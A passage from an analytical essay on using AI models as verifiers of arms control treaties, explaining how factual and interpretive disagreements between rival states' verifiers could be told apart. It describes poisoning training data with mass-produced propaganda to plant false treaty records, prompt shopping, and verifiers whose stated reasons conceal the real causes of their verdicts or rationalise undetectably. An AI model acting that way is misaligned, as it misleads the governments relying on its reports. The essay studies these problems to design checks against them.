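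They traced most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the spec. In one of their three examples, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the OpenAI model supplied it. Claude objected that leaving out established theories violated the spec's requirement for factual accuracy, while o3 found no false statement and passed the answer. The judges agreed about what the answer contained but not about whether an omission can be inaccurate. In another example, a user asked how a bank decides on loans and received a simplified teaching example. This time o3 was stricter, treating the answer as financial advice that needed a disclaimer, while Claude did not.

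The third example most resembles a treaty dispute. A user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini passed the refusal under a provision that lets a model push back politely, as a conscientious employee would, against a request that harms the user's own interests. Claude flagged it under another provision, which allows a model to transform material the user supplies. Each judge relied on a reasonable provision, much as the two sides in the ABM dispute relied on Statement D and Article V(1).

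Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard requests, so the judges would probably disagree less on routine ones. On the hardest requests, the share that all five OpenAI models failed depended heavily on the rule for combining verdicts. It was 9.7 per cent when a majority of judges had to object and 49.4 per cent when one objection was enough.

Average scores can conceal this kind of disagreement. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 requests against the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using one model from each company as a judge. When each company's judge applied that company's guidelines to its model, Anthropic's model complied 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Averaging all three judges gave similar scores, which slightly eases the worry that a state's verifier would favour the state that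 built it. However, the average includes the company's own judge, which shrinks any gap, and judges with equal averages can still disagree about individual cases, as Gemini and o3 did.

### The texts a model learns from

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet, so what the model learns about a treaty depends on what people have written about it. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that the amount of text may influence the model more than the text's authority does. News articles and reports by campaign groups are common, whereas official government statements are rare but carry much more legal weight.

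States could take advantage of this. The paper describes a network of websites called Pravda that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false narratives at least a third of the time. So far such campaigns have aimed at political opinion, but a state could use the same method to plant a false record of how the parties had applied a treaty. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider later practice, so the false record could change their reading. The paper suggests letting an agent consult only authenticated records of practice, which would protect the documents it looks up but not what it had already learned in training.

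If two governments start with models trained on much the same public text, the models will probably interpret most provisions the same way, and their disagreements should be scattered. A consistent difference is more likely if one government also trains its model on a large archive of its own documents that favor one side of a legal dispute. That difference would appear only on the provisions in dispute.

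AI verifiers can agree on a reading and still be wrong. Under one OpenAI provision discussed in *SpecEval*, models should prevent imminent harm, but they should also give only generic advice and admit that they lack expertise. The judges marked several answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the letter of the provision and missed its spirit, though one could reply that the provision does rule out detailed instructions. The Krasnoyarsk radar raised the same problem, because one sentence, read alone, allowed what the treaty's purpose seemed to forbid. Two verifiers from rival states could both read a treaty as literally as the judges read the provision, and their agreement would then be poor evidence of what the parties had meant.

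Models can also agree with one another more closely than with people. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of safety in models that handle images, compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of two other models and of human annotators. It used Cohen's kappa, which resembles Fleiss' measure but compares two judges at a time. GPT-5 scored 0.82 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.83 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 0.68 with the annotators. Overlapping training texts are one possible reason, though the study did not test for causes.

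Some lawyers see the size of the training data as an advantage. Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge, argued in a case about the meaning of "landscaping" that models learn from so much everyday writing that they can help show how ordinary people use words. Treaty interpretation also starts from ordinary meaning. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) reports that proponents consider the models already "good enough" for judges to seriously consider using them in real cases.

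*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 138 invented insurance claims that each depended on the wording of a policy. More than 1,300 Americans had already judged the same claims. Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4 gave answers closest to theirs. With the cut-off that best fitted the human answers, it predicted the majority view 83 per cent of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61 per cent of the time. In one claim, an artist filled a bath with paint, the bath cracked, and the paint ruined the walls. The policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17 per cent of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage.

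### Training on opinions and past verdicts

A government that wanted a verifier to apply its own reading of a treaty could fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The model would learn the government's conclusions and arguments from legal opinions, but it might learn only the conclusions from past verdicts, and a set of verdicts usually fits more than one rule.

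Suppose Belmark trains its verifier on 200 past verdicts, each clearing a launcher that spent less than a week in a repair depot. The verifier could learn that repairs never count as stationing, or that stays of less than a week never do. Both rules fit all 200 verdicts, but they give different answers for a launcher that spends three weeks in repair, or four days on a hilltop with its crew on alert. Belmark's verifier should differ from Arland's consistently on cases like the old ones, and much less predictably on new kinds of case.

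Fine-tuning can also change a model's verdicts without teaching it a reading. Purushothama and colleagues compared several models before and after instruction tuning, a standard kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to carry out requests and is not specific to insurance. The smaller of two Llama models called 80 of the 138 losses covered before the tuning and none afterwards. Google's Gemma went from 39 to 131, and the larger Llama from 28 to 59. Purushothama and colleagues liken the models that gave every claim the same answer to a stopped clock. Two verifiers with such opposite biases would show a constant difference across every class of case, and a lawyer would find no reading behind it.

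Past verdicts can also influence a model that receives them with a case. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that sympathy did not, and that in this respect GPT-4o resembled law students more than professional judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* explains that such experiments try to distinguish "formalist" judges, who follow legal rules strictly, from "realist" ones, who can also be swayed by fairness or sympathy. If treaty verifiers lean formalist, two states' verifiers could each follow their own state's past verdicts, and their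 decisions would not converge however many cases they heard.

Verifiers could also disagree because different people fine-tuned them. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that international lawyers from different specialities may favour different bodies of law, perhaps without noticing. Training on human approval also tends to make models tell users what they want to hear. The paper raises the concern that such an agent might strain a treaty's wording in its own state's favour, or assume unlikely facts that would make the state's conduct legal. In the second case, two verifiers would disagree about the facts, but the cause would still be their training.

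### Written instructions

The easiest way to give a verifier a reading is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any case. A government could, for example, instruct its verifier that an overnight stay for repairs is not stationing. If the verifier obeyed, it would disagree with the other government's verifier on every repair stay and on nothing else, as in the example of the 1,000 launchers. The other government might never see the instruction. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the parties could publish their system prompts, but each would then need a way to check that the other side's agents were using the published version.

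Longer instructions may not work so well. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They then gave each model its own ranking as a system prompt and tested it on dilemmas in which those values conflicted. The prompt seldom brought the model's choices closer to its ranking and often moved them further away. They cite an earlier study in which similar prompts improved the match by about 23 per cent for a set of three values but only about 4 per cent for a set of six. Ranking values is vaguer than applying a definition, so one clear sentence about repairs would probably have more effect. A hundred-page manual on treaty interpretation might leave many verdicts unchanged, and a verifier that followed it only some of the time would differ from its rival without a clear pattern, even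 on the kind of case the manual addressed.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the instructions. Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about 138 insurance claims, wording the question for each claim in nine ways, for instance whether the policy covered the loss, whether it did not, or whether the model agreed with a statement that it did. Models kept to one answer about coverage across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. Adding a "not" to the statement changed the share of losses that the larger Llama model called covered by more than 40 percentage points, whereas a consistent model's share would have stayed the same.

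That result is too harsh, because some of the nine wordings would confuse people as well ("do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered"). Without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were consistent in a third of cases. Most of the models had also had little training beyond the basic stages, so the figures are weaker evidence about newer ones. Even so, if Arland asks whether Belmark has broken the treaty and Belmark asks whether it has complied, the same model could give each government the answer it wanted. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the outcome keeps rewording the question until the model gives the answer they want.

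### Rules of interpretation

A government can give a verifier instructions for interpreting a word instead of a definition. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested the effect of such instructions on five openly available models. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, and asked each model whether chatbot answers in real conversations complied. Without instructions on interpretation, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. For two very broad rules, one requiring "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

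The researchers then told each model to interpret the rules narrowly, keeping close to the text, or broadly, according to their purpose. When these two instructions led a model to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict matched the one it had given without guidance. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad interpretation, some more than others, but the direction depended on the rule. For example, most of them interpreted a rule on minimising existential risks to humanity broadly and a rule against harming or offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly. A model can therefore have a default method of interpretation that nobody chose, and that method can change from one provision to another.

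Giving all five models the same method of interpretation usually reduced their disagreement. The researchers tested 12 methods, most of them adapted from canons that American courts use to interpret statutes, on the five rules the models had disagreed about most. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all five models agree, about 0.72 bits when one disagrees with the rest and about 0.97 bits when they split three to two. Average entropy was at or near its highest when the models had no method. Agreement improved under many of the methods for some rules, but under only a few for others, such as the one about humanity's benefit.

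Limiting interpreters to fewer methods can increase disagreement, although the paper also argues that in principle it cannot, because there are fewer ways to differ. Suppose eleven of twelve methods lead to a finding of breach and the twelfth does not. Interpreters who choose among all twelve will nearly always agree, but if a treaty limits them to the twelfth and one of the others, they may split evenly. Treaty parties who agree on a short list of methods would benefit from testing it on real cases before adopting it.

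The treaty-following agents that Maas and Olasunkanmi propose could also disagree. Some states turn treaties into domestic law before applying them, and their agents might then follow domestic principles of interpretation. American courts, for example, have sometimes weighed the elements of treaty interpretation differently from the Vienna Convention. *Treaty-Following AI* concludes that the agents of different states could apply different methods to the same treaty and reach different results. Even agents that all follow the Convention could diverge, because it requires them to consider other relevant rules of international law, of which there are many. To keep the search manageable, the paper suggests that an agent could consult one body of law at a time and stop when it finds guidance. Two agents that started with different bodies of law might then reach different answers.

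A disagreement over method should stay constant across provisions, but it need not favour the same state each time. At the Belmark depot, the ordinary meaning of "station" helps Belmark and the treaty's purpose helps Arland, but on another provision it could be the reverse. So a verifier that really applied a textual method would sometimes have to rule against the government that built it.

Maas and Olasunkanmi distinguish the "best" interpretation, which a neutral judge would reach, from a "defensible" one, which a state's own lawyers would argue for. They doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests when several interpretations were legally defensible. Differences between states' interpretations might be tolerable if they were small and each state still met the core of its obligation. Other states are more likely to tolerate them from an agent that only has to keep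 its own conduct lawful than from a verifier that publicly accuses another state, because an accusation is hard to overlook as a minor difference in implementation.

A model that has a method also may not use it. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments in which two legal scholars asked chatbots about customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as law. The chatbots could explain correctly how to identify such a rule, which requires evidence of what states themselves do and say. But when the scholars pressed them on how they had reached their own answers, it emerged that they had searched the literature in general and relied on sources such as reports by non-profit groups. Two verifiers could therefore claim to use the same method and still read a treaty differently because neither had applied it.

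### Treaties in several languages

Two verifiers could also differ because each reads the treaty in its own state's language. Suppose Arland's text says "station" and Belmark's uses a verb closer to "be present". Each verifier might apply its own text correctly and reach a verdict that embarrasses its own government, because Belmark's would report the repair stays as breaches and Arland's might not. The difference would be constant and limited to provisions where the texts diverge. Russia's complaint about armed drones under the INF Treaty involved such a provision, since the Russian text suited its case especially well.

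*Treaty-Following AI* leaves open whether having several authentic texts would increase or reduce disagreement between AI agents. Agents might adopt different meanings from the versions they use in daily practice, or each might consult all the versions and use one to clarify another. The Vienna Convention's rule for reconciling texts requires the second approach. It is also easy to arrange, because a model that can read all the languages can receive all the texts with every case. The experiments on insurance claims and on the 56 rules used only English, so they don't help predict which outcome is more likely.

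### Chance, and newer models

Verifiers trained on the same reading can also disagree, because a model's answers to the same question can vary. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models on 500 legal questions and counted a question as unstable if a model did not always answer it the same way. The models were unstable on 10.6, 43.0 and 50.4 per cent of the questions. If these instabilities had been unrelated, all three models would have been unstable on about 11 or 12 questions in common, but the actual number was 24. This suggests that some questions were hard for every model, though most of the instability was specific to one model or another. Arland and Belmark could therefore buy identical verifiers, give them identical files and still receive opposite verdicts on some cases.

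Studies with newer models have found both patterns of disagreement, though on tasks further from law. In *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same answers, and most of their disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The paper attributes these to borderline cases and reports no systematic shift. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) found something closer to a constant difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 2,000 summaries of a model's reasoning using the same definitions and scoring guide, and Claude gave lower average scores on nearly every feature defined in advance. Both judges still scored these features higher when the model had reasoned with more effort.

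A steady offset of that kind may come from requiring stronger proof of the same feature rather than defining the feature differently. In a treaty, the offset would matter most near a threshold. Two verifiers could rank every suspicious site in the same order and disagree only about where on the list the violations begin.

GPT-5 and two other recent models agreed closely, with kappas above 0.8, when judging safety in conversations about images. They were not applying a long rulebook to requests chosen to be difficult. Because hard questions and vague rules lower agreement whichever models are judging, this result does not show that the problem Zhang and colleagues found has gone away.

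### How far this is from a treaty

In most of these experiments the facts were not in doubt. The judges had the complete chatbot answer or insurance claim in front of them, so nothing corresponded to a blurred satellite image or a missing gate log. The experiments are therefore useful for studying interpretive disagreement by itself, but they can't show what happens when a verifier's reading affects which evidence it looks for.

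The rules also differed from a treaty. A company can rewrite its guidelines whenever it likes, and they contain phrases far vaguer than most arms control obligations. They also lack the negotiating record and decades of practice that shaped the ABM dispute. Treaty verifiers might agree more often than these judges did, because the text is more precise, or less often, because they have much more material to build a case from. The nearest test in international law is the Jessup moot court, a student competition that tests how well entrants argue an assigned side rather than whether they can decide which side is right. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that AI-generated written arguments entered anonymously in the 2025 competition earned average to superior scores, with judges praising their organisation and clarity but finding the legal analysis weak.

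It is also unclear whether Chinese and American models would read a treaty differently when their governments disagree about it. The panel that judged the 56 rules combined two models from the Chinese company Alibaba with three from American companies, but those rules concerned the behaviour of chatbots.

None of these experiments trained two models on opposed readings of one text. The judges differed because different companies made them, whereas rival verifiers might be made to differ deliberately. The ABM Treaty would suit a test of this. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on Sofaer's arguments and another on Nunn's, then ask both about the same invented weapons tests. If the training worked, the copies would disagree about every laser tested in orbit and about little else. The most informative case would be the heat-seeking rocket proposed for Delta 181, which was hard to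 classify even under the permissive reading. A copy that had learned Sofaer's argument would have to work out whether the rocket used "other physical principles", while one that had only learned to approve American tests would approve it regardless.

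## Telling the two kinds apart in AI verdicts

Researchers who trained one copy of a model on Sofaer's arguments and another on Nunn's would know in advance why the copies disagreed about a laser in orbit. Governments will seldom know that much about a rival's verifier, and a verdict of "violation" or "no violation" doesn't show whether the disagreement is factual or interpretive. Patterns across hundreds of verdicts can help, but governments need more than the verdict when a dispute concerns a single radar or test, as many treaty disputes do.

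### What a verifier would have to report

A verifier would have to report its finding of fact, its reading and the step that joins them, and keep the three apart. For the Belmark depot, Arland's verifier might return this:

1. Finding: four missile launchers stood in the shed from Tuesday evening until Friday morning, according to the gate log and two satellite images.
2. Reading: a party "stations" a launcher if it keeps the launcher in the zone overnight.
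3. Application: each launcher spent three nights in the zone, so Belmark stationed four launchers there.

If Belmark's verifier returned the same first line but a different second one, both governments could see that they disagreed about the treaty. The second line has to be precise enough for someone else to apply it to a new case. Citing the provision or writing "the ordinary meaning of 'station'" is not enough, because models can interpret the same rule differently, as Zhang and colleagues found with their three judges.

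The third line shows disagreements that remain when the first two lines match, such as whether a launcher six hours from firing is "ready" for use.

A verdict of "no violation" can also hide a lack of evidence. The verifier may have examined the depot and found cranes, or it may have had no images of the depot. Its verdict should therefore list the places and dates that its evidence covered.

### Two probabilities in one verdict

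A verifier may be unsure of the facts, of the reading, or of both. It can combine the two uncertainties with a standard rule of probability:

P(violation) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(the facts breach r, given the evidence)

Here *r* is a possible reading, and P(*r*) is the probability that *r* is correct. The last term is the probability, given the evidence, that the state did something *r* forbids. The verifier multiplies these two probabilities for each reading and adds the results.

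Suppose three verifiers assess a report that the United States has tested a laser weapon in orbit. Such a test is legal under the permissive reading of the ABM Treaty and illegal under the restrictive one, so the probability of a violation is the probability that the restrictive reading is correct times the probability that the test took place. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

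| Verifier | Restrictive reading is correct | Test took place | Violation | Violation after new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| Permissive | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| Doubting | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.865 |

The accusing verifier disagrees with the permissive verifier only about how to interpret the treaty, and with the doubting verifier only about the facts of the test. The "Violation" column alone would not show this difference, because it records just one accusation and two denials.

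The last column shows the result after all three verifiers receive a tracking record that is 100 times more likely to exist if the test took place than if it did not, which multiplies the odds of a test by 100. The doubting verifier's odds go from 4 to 1 against to 25 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 0.96, and the gap between it and the accusing verifier shrinks from 0.675 to about 0.03. The gap between the accusing and permissive verifiers grows slightly, from 0.76 to 0.80, because their disagreement about the treaty matters more when the test is more certain. Proof that no test had happened would bring both of their estimates close to zero, but they would disagree again about the next laser. To agree on the law, they would need new evidence about the treaty, such as a recording of what Karpov said in September 1971.

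A single probability of violation doesn't show whether a disagreement is about the facts or the treaty's meaning. A verifier that put 0.2 on the restrictive reading and 0.9 on the test having occurred would report 0.18, the same as the verifier that found the test unlikely, but for nearly the opposite reasons. Verifiers would have to publish both probabilities.

The probability of a reading is harder to interpret than the probability of a test. Evidence may eventually show whether a test happened, but there may never be comparable evidence that a reading was right. If the treaty has a tribunal, P(*r*) could mean the chance that the tribunal would adopt the reading, which could be checked against later rulings. Otherwise it measures only the verifier's confidence. A government that had already chosen its reading could set that reading's probability to 1, and its verifier would then report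 only how likely a breach was under that reading. This would at least make the government's position explicit.

The formula also assumes that evidence about the parties' conduct has no bearing on which reading is correct, which is not always true. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice can help establish what a treaty means. If both superpowers had tested lasers in orbit for years without protest, those tests would have supported the permissive reading, and a verifier would have had to revise P(*r*) as well.

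### Running the swap test

With human governments, an analyst can only imagine one side accepting the other's facts or the other's reading. AI verifiers allow an actual experiment, because their owners can change what a verifier receives and run it again. The procedure would go like this:

1. Each verifier writes its findings and its reading in two separate documents.
2. Each verifier reaches a verdict again from its own two documents, without the original images and logs. If the verdict changes, the documents have left out something that mattered.
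3. Arland's verifier receives Belmark's findings and keeps its own reading.
4. Arland's verifier goes back to its own findings and receives Belmark's reading.
5. Arland's verifier receives both of Belmark's documents. It should now return Belmark's verdict. If it does not, the two verifiers apply the same reading to the same findings differently, or one of them is not following its documents.
6. The governments repeat steps 3 to 5 with Belmark's verifier and Arland's documents.

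A model can answer the same question differently on different days, so the governments would need to run each combination many times. The test only compares verdicts on different documents, so it would not require a theory of how law differs from fact.

There are two sets of findings and two readings, so there are four combinations. Two of them are the original verdicts, breach for Arland and no breach for Belmark. The other two show what kind of disagreement it is:

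| Belmark's findings, Arland's reading | Arland's findings, Belmark's reading | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No breach | Breach | Factual |
| Breach | No breach | Interpretive |
| No breach | No breach | Mixed: the charge depends on both Arland's findings and its reading |
| Breach | Breach | Mixed: the defence depends on both Belmark's findings and its reading |

In the last row, neither swap alone changes the verdict of Arland's verifier. At the depot, for example, Arland's verifier might find that the launchers had a permanent base there and hold that any overnight stay was illegal, while Belmark's might find a three-day repair and hold that only permanent bases were illegal. A three-day repair is a breach under Arland's reading, and a permanent base is a breach under Belmark's, so Arland's verifier would clear Belmark only if it accepted both of Belmark's documents. Belmark's verifier,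 however, would switch to reporting a breach after either swap. In the third row the positions are reversed, and neither swap alone changes the verdict of Belmark's verifier. An analyst who tested only one verifier could therefore conclude that the facts alone would settle a dispute that also depends on the reading.

The laser example shows why nobody can say what percentage of a mixed dispute is factual. The percentage depends on whether the analyst swaps the findings or the reading first, and both orders are valid. Suppose a fourth verifier is both permissive and doubting, with 0.1 on the restrictive reading and 0.2 on the test. It returns 0.02, while the accusing verifier returns 0.855. With the accuser's findings it would return 0.095, and with the accuser's reading 0.18. If the analyst swaps the findings first, they account for 0.075 of the gap and the reading for 0.76. If the analyst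 swaps the reading first, it accounts for 0.16 and the findings for 0.675.

### A limit on training operations

A hypothetical AI treaty limits each party to 10²⁵ operations for training any one model. Belmark's national laboratory uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations to adjust a new model's parameters and another 4 × 10²⁴ to run an older model that writes practice problems for the new one, known as synthetic data. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is over the limit, but the laboratory is under it if only adjusting the parameters counts as training.

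If both verifiers accept these figures, swapping the readings reverses each verdict and swapping the findings changes nothing, so the disagreement is interpretive. But Belmark's verifier might also have found that the synthetic data took only 1 × 10²⁴ operations:

| Operations spent on synthetic data | If synthetic data counts | If only training proper counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁴ (Arland's finding) | 1.2 × 10²⁵: breach | 8 × 10²⁴: no breach |
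| 1 × 10²⁴ (Belmark's finding) | 9 × 10²⁴: no breach | 8 × 10²⁴: no breach |

Arland's charge now needs both its own figure and its own counting rule, and it fails if Arland gives up either.

The European Union already has a counting rule for a threshold of the same size. Under its AI Act, developers have extra duties for models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, though such models are not banned. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission generally expects developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes generating synthetic data, unless the data are publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to distinguish those from other public data. A developer who generates 100 non-public samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100,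 because it took all 100 to get those ten.

Under this rule, Belmark's laboratory would be over the threshold if it kept its practice problems private and under it if they were publicly accessible. Whether the problems were public, which was irrelevant under both simpler readings, would decide the case. The rule also leaves room for argument about discarded work. Rejected samples count, but failed experiments in generating synthetic data do not if the developer discards the results, so a laboratory could try to describe a bad batch of samples as a failed experiment.

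The same guidelines define "training compute" in two ways. In deciding whether a model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold, the term means the cumulative total. For models below that level, it means only the computation that directly contributes to updating parameters. A verifier that had learned the second definition would calculate 8 × 10²⁴ for Belmark's laboratory and could cite an official text in support.

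More developers will soon have to apply the rule. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The EU gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

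If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, draws the line elsewhere. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters and mentions data generation only under a separate term. Belmark's synthetic data therefore probably would not count, though the laboratory would still far exceed the draft's cap of 10²⁴. The definition does include "iterative self-play", in which a model learns from material it produces during training, so if the new model had written its own problems as it trained, the laboratory might have had to count them. According to the commentary, numerical caps pre-empt disputes over how to interpret qualitative language, but there could still be a dispute over whether Belmark's synthetic data counts towards this cap.

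The parties could also agree on a counting rule and disagree about the count. One method in the Commission's guidelines multiplies the number of chips *N*, the time in seconds *L*, each chip's peak speed *H* in operations per second, and the share of that speed *U* that the chips actually reach:

C = N × L × H × U

If 20,000 chips run for a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is 8 × 10²⁴ operations. A verifier that assumed 60 per cent would get 1.2 × 10²⁵, the same total that Arland's verifier reached by including synthetic data. This disagreement is factual, much like the one over how rock in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves. The Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent in either direction, so a developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the real figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵.

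Inspectors could narrow the factual disagreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Inspectors could check the record by re-running some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart think one would be hard to arrange.

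They also see promise in limiting the flow of data between groups of chips, so that the chips can still generate text but can't efficiently join a large training run. This would suit a treaty that counts only training itself. If the treaty also counted the production of synthetic data, the method would leave a large gap, because language models make synthetic data by generating text.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

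An AI's report of its factual findings and its reading of the treaty is useful only if they produced the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers and explain the choice. They attached an invented label to each answer, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again. A model that considered only the quality of the answers would have made the same choice both times.

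On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, and its explanations never mentioned dates. On creative writing, the shift for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, and its explanations didn't mention dates either. Gemma and Qwen mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations of factual answers, but the dates still shifted their choices by more than 30 points. A treaty verifier might similarly trust a satellite image more because their own government's agency supplied it, but cite only the shape of the vehicles in their report.

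These were older models, but newer ones' explanations are also hard to rely on. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examined judges including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which favoured answers that displayed citations. When a cited answer won, the judges described it as better supported or easier to trace. They sometimes also mentioned the citations after declaring a tie, so a judge can mention a feature that did not decide its verdict. The paper therefore treats explanations as supporting evidence, not proof of what caused a choice.

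Legal questions may make it harder to tell whether a model's written reasoning is what led to its answer. On some problems, a model has to write out sound reasoning to reach the right answer, so its written steps are probably the real ones. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that in law a doubtful premise can make an answer easier to reach, and warns that a very capable agent could rationalise so well that nobody would notice. It suggests that treaty parties could instead stress-test agents until they agree that the conclusions are acceptable, much as people assess human judges by whether they decide similar cases alike. The paper is cautious about this comparison because people can assume that a human judge shares the legal concepts of those who wrote the law, but may not be able to assume this of a model.

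The swap test relies less on explanations because it looks at how a verdict changes when the inputs change, as Marioriyad and colleagues did with their labels. But it still starts from documents that the verifier wrote. If the verifier relied on the source of an image and left this out of its documents, its verdict may change in step 2, when it has only those documents to work from. A verifier that is good at rationalising would pass that step, because its documents would support the verdict even though the verdict wasn't based on them.

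New cases are a better check on such a verifier. If Belmark's verifier reports that repairs never count as stationing, Arland can give it an invented file about launchers under repair in an Arland depot, with every other detail unchanged. If the verifier reports a breach, it did not use the reading it stated.

### When the reading shapes the findings

The swap test also assumes that a verifier would have made the same findings under a different reading. A reading determines which facts matter, so it can affect what the verifier records. A verifier that reads the treaty as banning any overnight stay needs little more than the gate log, while one that reads it as banning only permanent bases will look for barracks, fuel stores and duty rosters. Arland's verifier might never mention the barracks beside the depot, and would then lack the facts to apply Belmark's reading in step 4. The two sets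 of findings would also look different, so an interpretive disagreement could appear factual even though the findings didn't contradict each other.

A partial remedy is to lock the findings before the verifier considers the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had AI judges compare summaries by language models with summaries by older software. The summaries had true labels, false labels or none. Misleading labels affected both the judges' choices and their explanations. In one version, the judge first wrote notes on each summary, quoting the source, and could not change them afterwards. It then scored the summaries from the notes alone, and the labels had much less effect.

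A treaty verifier could lock its findings in the same way, before it received either reading. This would prevent it from adjusting the findings to suit a verdict, but any fact it had failed to record would still be missing. A verifier given no information about the treaty might also fail to pick out the important details among the thousands in a satellite image. The governments could therefore agree on a list of questions that covers every disputed reading, such as how many nights the launchers stayed, whether crews slept nearby, and whether the engines were in place. Both verifiers would have to answer every question or report that the evidence was missing. The governments would need to know the rival readings before they could write this list.

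Marioriyad and colleagues varied the labels on the material but not the rules for judging it, and so did Tapwal and colleagues. Their results therefore do not show how strongly the reading of a rule affects what a model notices. Researchers could measure this by giving copies of one model the same satellite images but different readings of "station", and asking each copy to list what it saw before reaching a verdict. If only the copies with Belmark's reading listed the barracks, the reading would have changed the findings.

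## Bodies that can establish facts

If two governments' verifiers disagree about how many launchers were in Belmark's shed, a third body has to establish the number. It needs access to the shed and the gate log, and enough technical skill to tell a launcher from a crane under a tarpaulin, or it may miscount. It also has to be independent of both governments and keep to the facts, or one side will probably reject even a correct answer. Belmark might let an outside body count its launchers but not let the same body decide what "station" means.

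Some treaties name in advance a body that can establish facts, such as the neutral expert in the Indus Waters Treaty. In other cases, states have created one after a dispute began.

### Commissions of inquiry

Delegates to the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 drew up rules for international commissions of inquiry, which are temporary panels that investigate a single incident. The *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1907) recommends these commissions for disputes that arise from "a difference of opinion on points of facts" and involve neither honour nor vital interests. It recommends arbitration for disputes about the interpretation of treaties.

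To set up a commission, the two governments sign an agreement that lists the facts in question and defines the commissioners' powers. Unless they agree otherwise, each government picks two commissioners, only one of whom may be its own national, and the four choose a fifth. The commission hears both sides and decides by majority. Its powers to gather evidence are weak because it can visit a site only with the host state's permission, and the parties promise to help only "as fully as they may think possible". Its report is limited to a statement of facts, and the parties remain free to decide what to do about it.

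Britain and Russia used the 1899 version of these rules after the Dogger Bank incident. In the early hours of 22 October 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, part of Russia's Baltic fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to the Far East. Its commander, Admiral Rojdestvensky, had received warnings of Japanese torpedo boats. His ships opened fire among about thirty British trawlers and kept firing for at least ten minutes, killing two fishermen, wounding six and sinking one boat.

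France suggested an inquiry, and the two governments appointed five admirals, one each from the British, Russian, American, French and Austrian navies. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, the governments asked the admirals to establish what had happened and to decide who was to blame and to what degree. Deciding blame went beyond the 1899 rules, which confined a commission of inquiry to the facts.

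Choate (1905), in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*, sent Washington a translation of the admirals' report. According to the report, a Russian transport that had fallen behind with engine trouble radioed at 8.45 in the evening that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. It had actually met and fired on a Swedish ship and some other vessels. Rojdestvensky calculated that the attackers could reach him at about one o'clock. Around that time his lookouts saw a green rocket, the fishing fleet's signal to trawl on the starboard tack, and then an unlit vessel that they took for a torpedo boat. Another Russian division had passed the same trawlers shortly before, lit up the nearest with a searchlight and sailed on.

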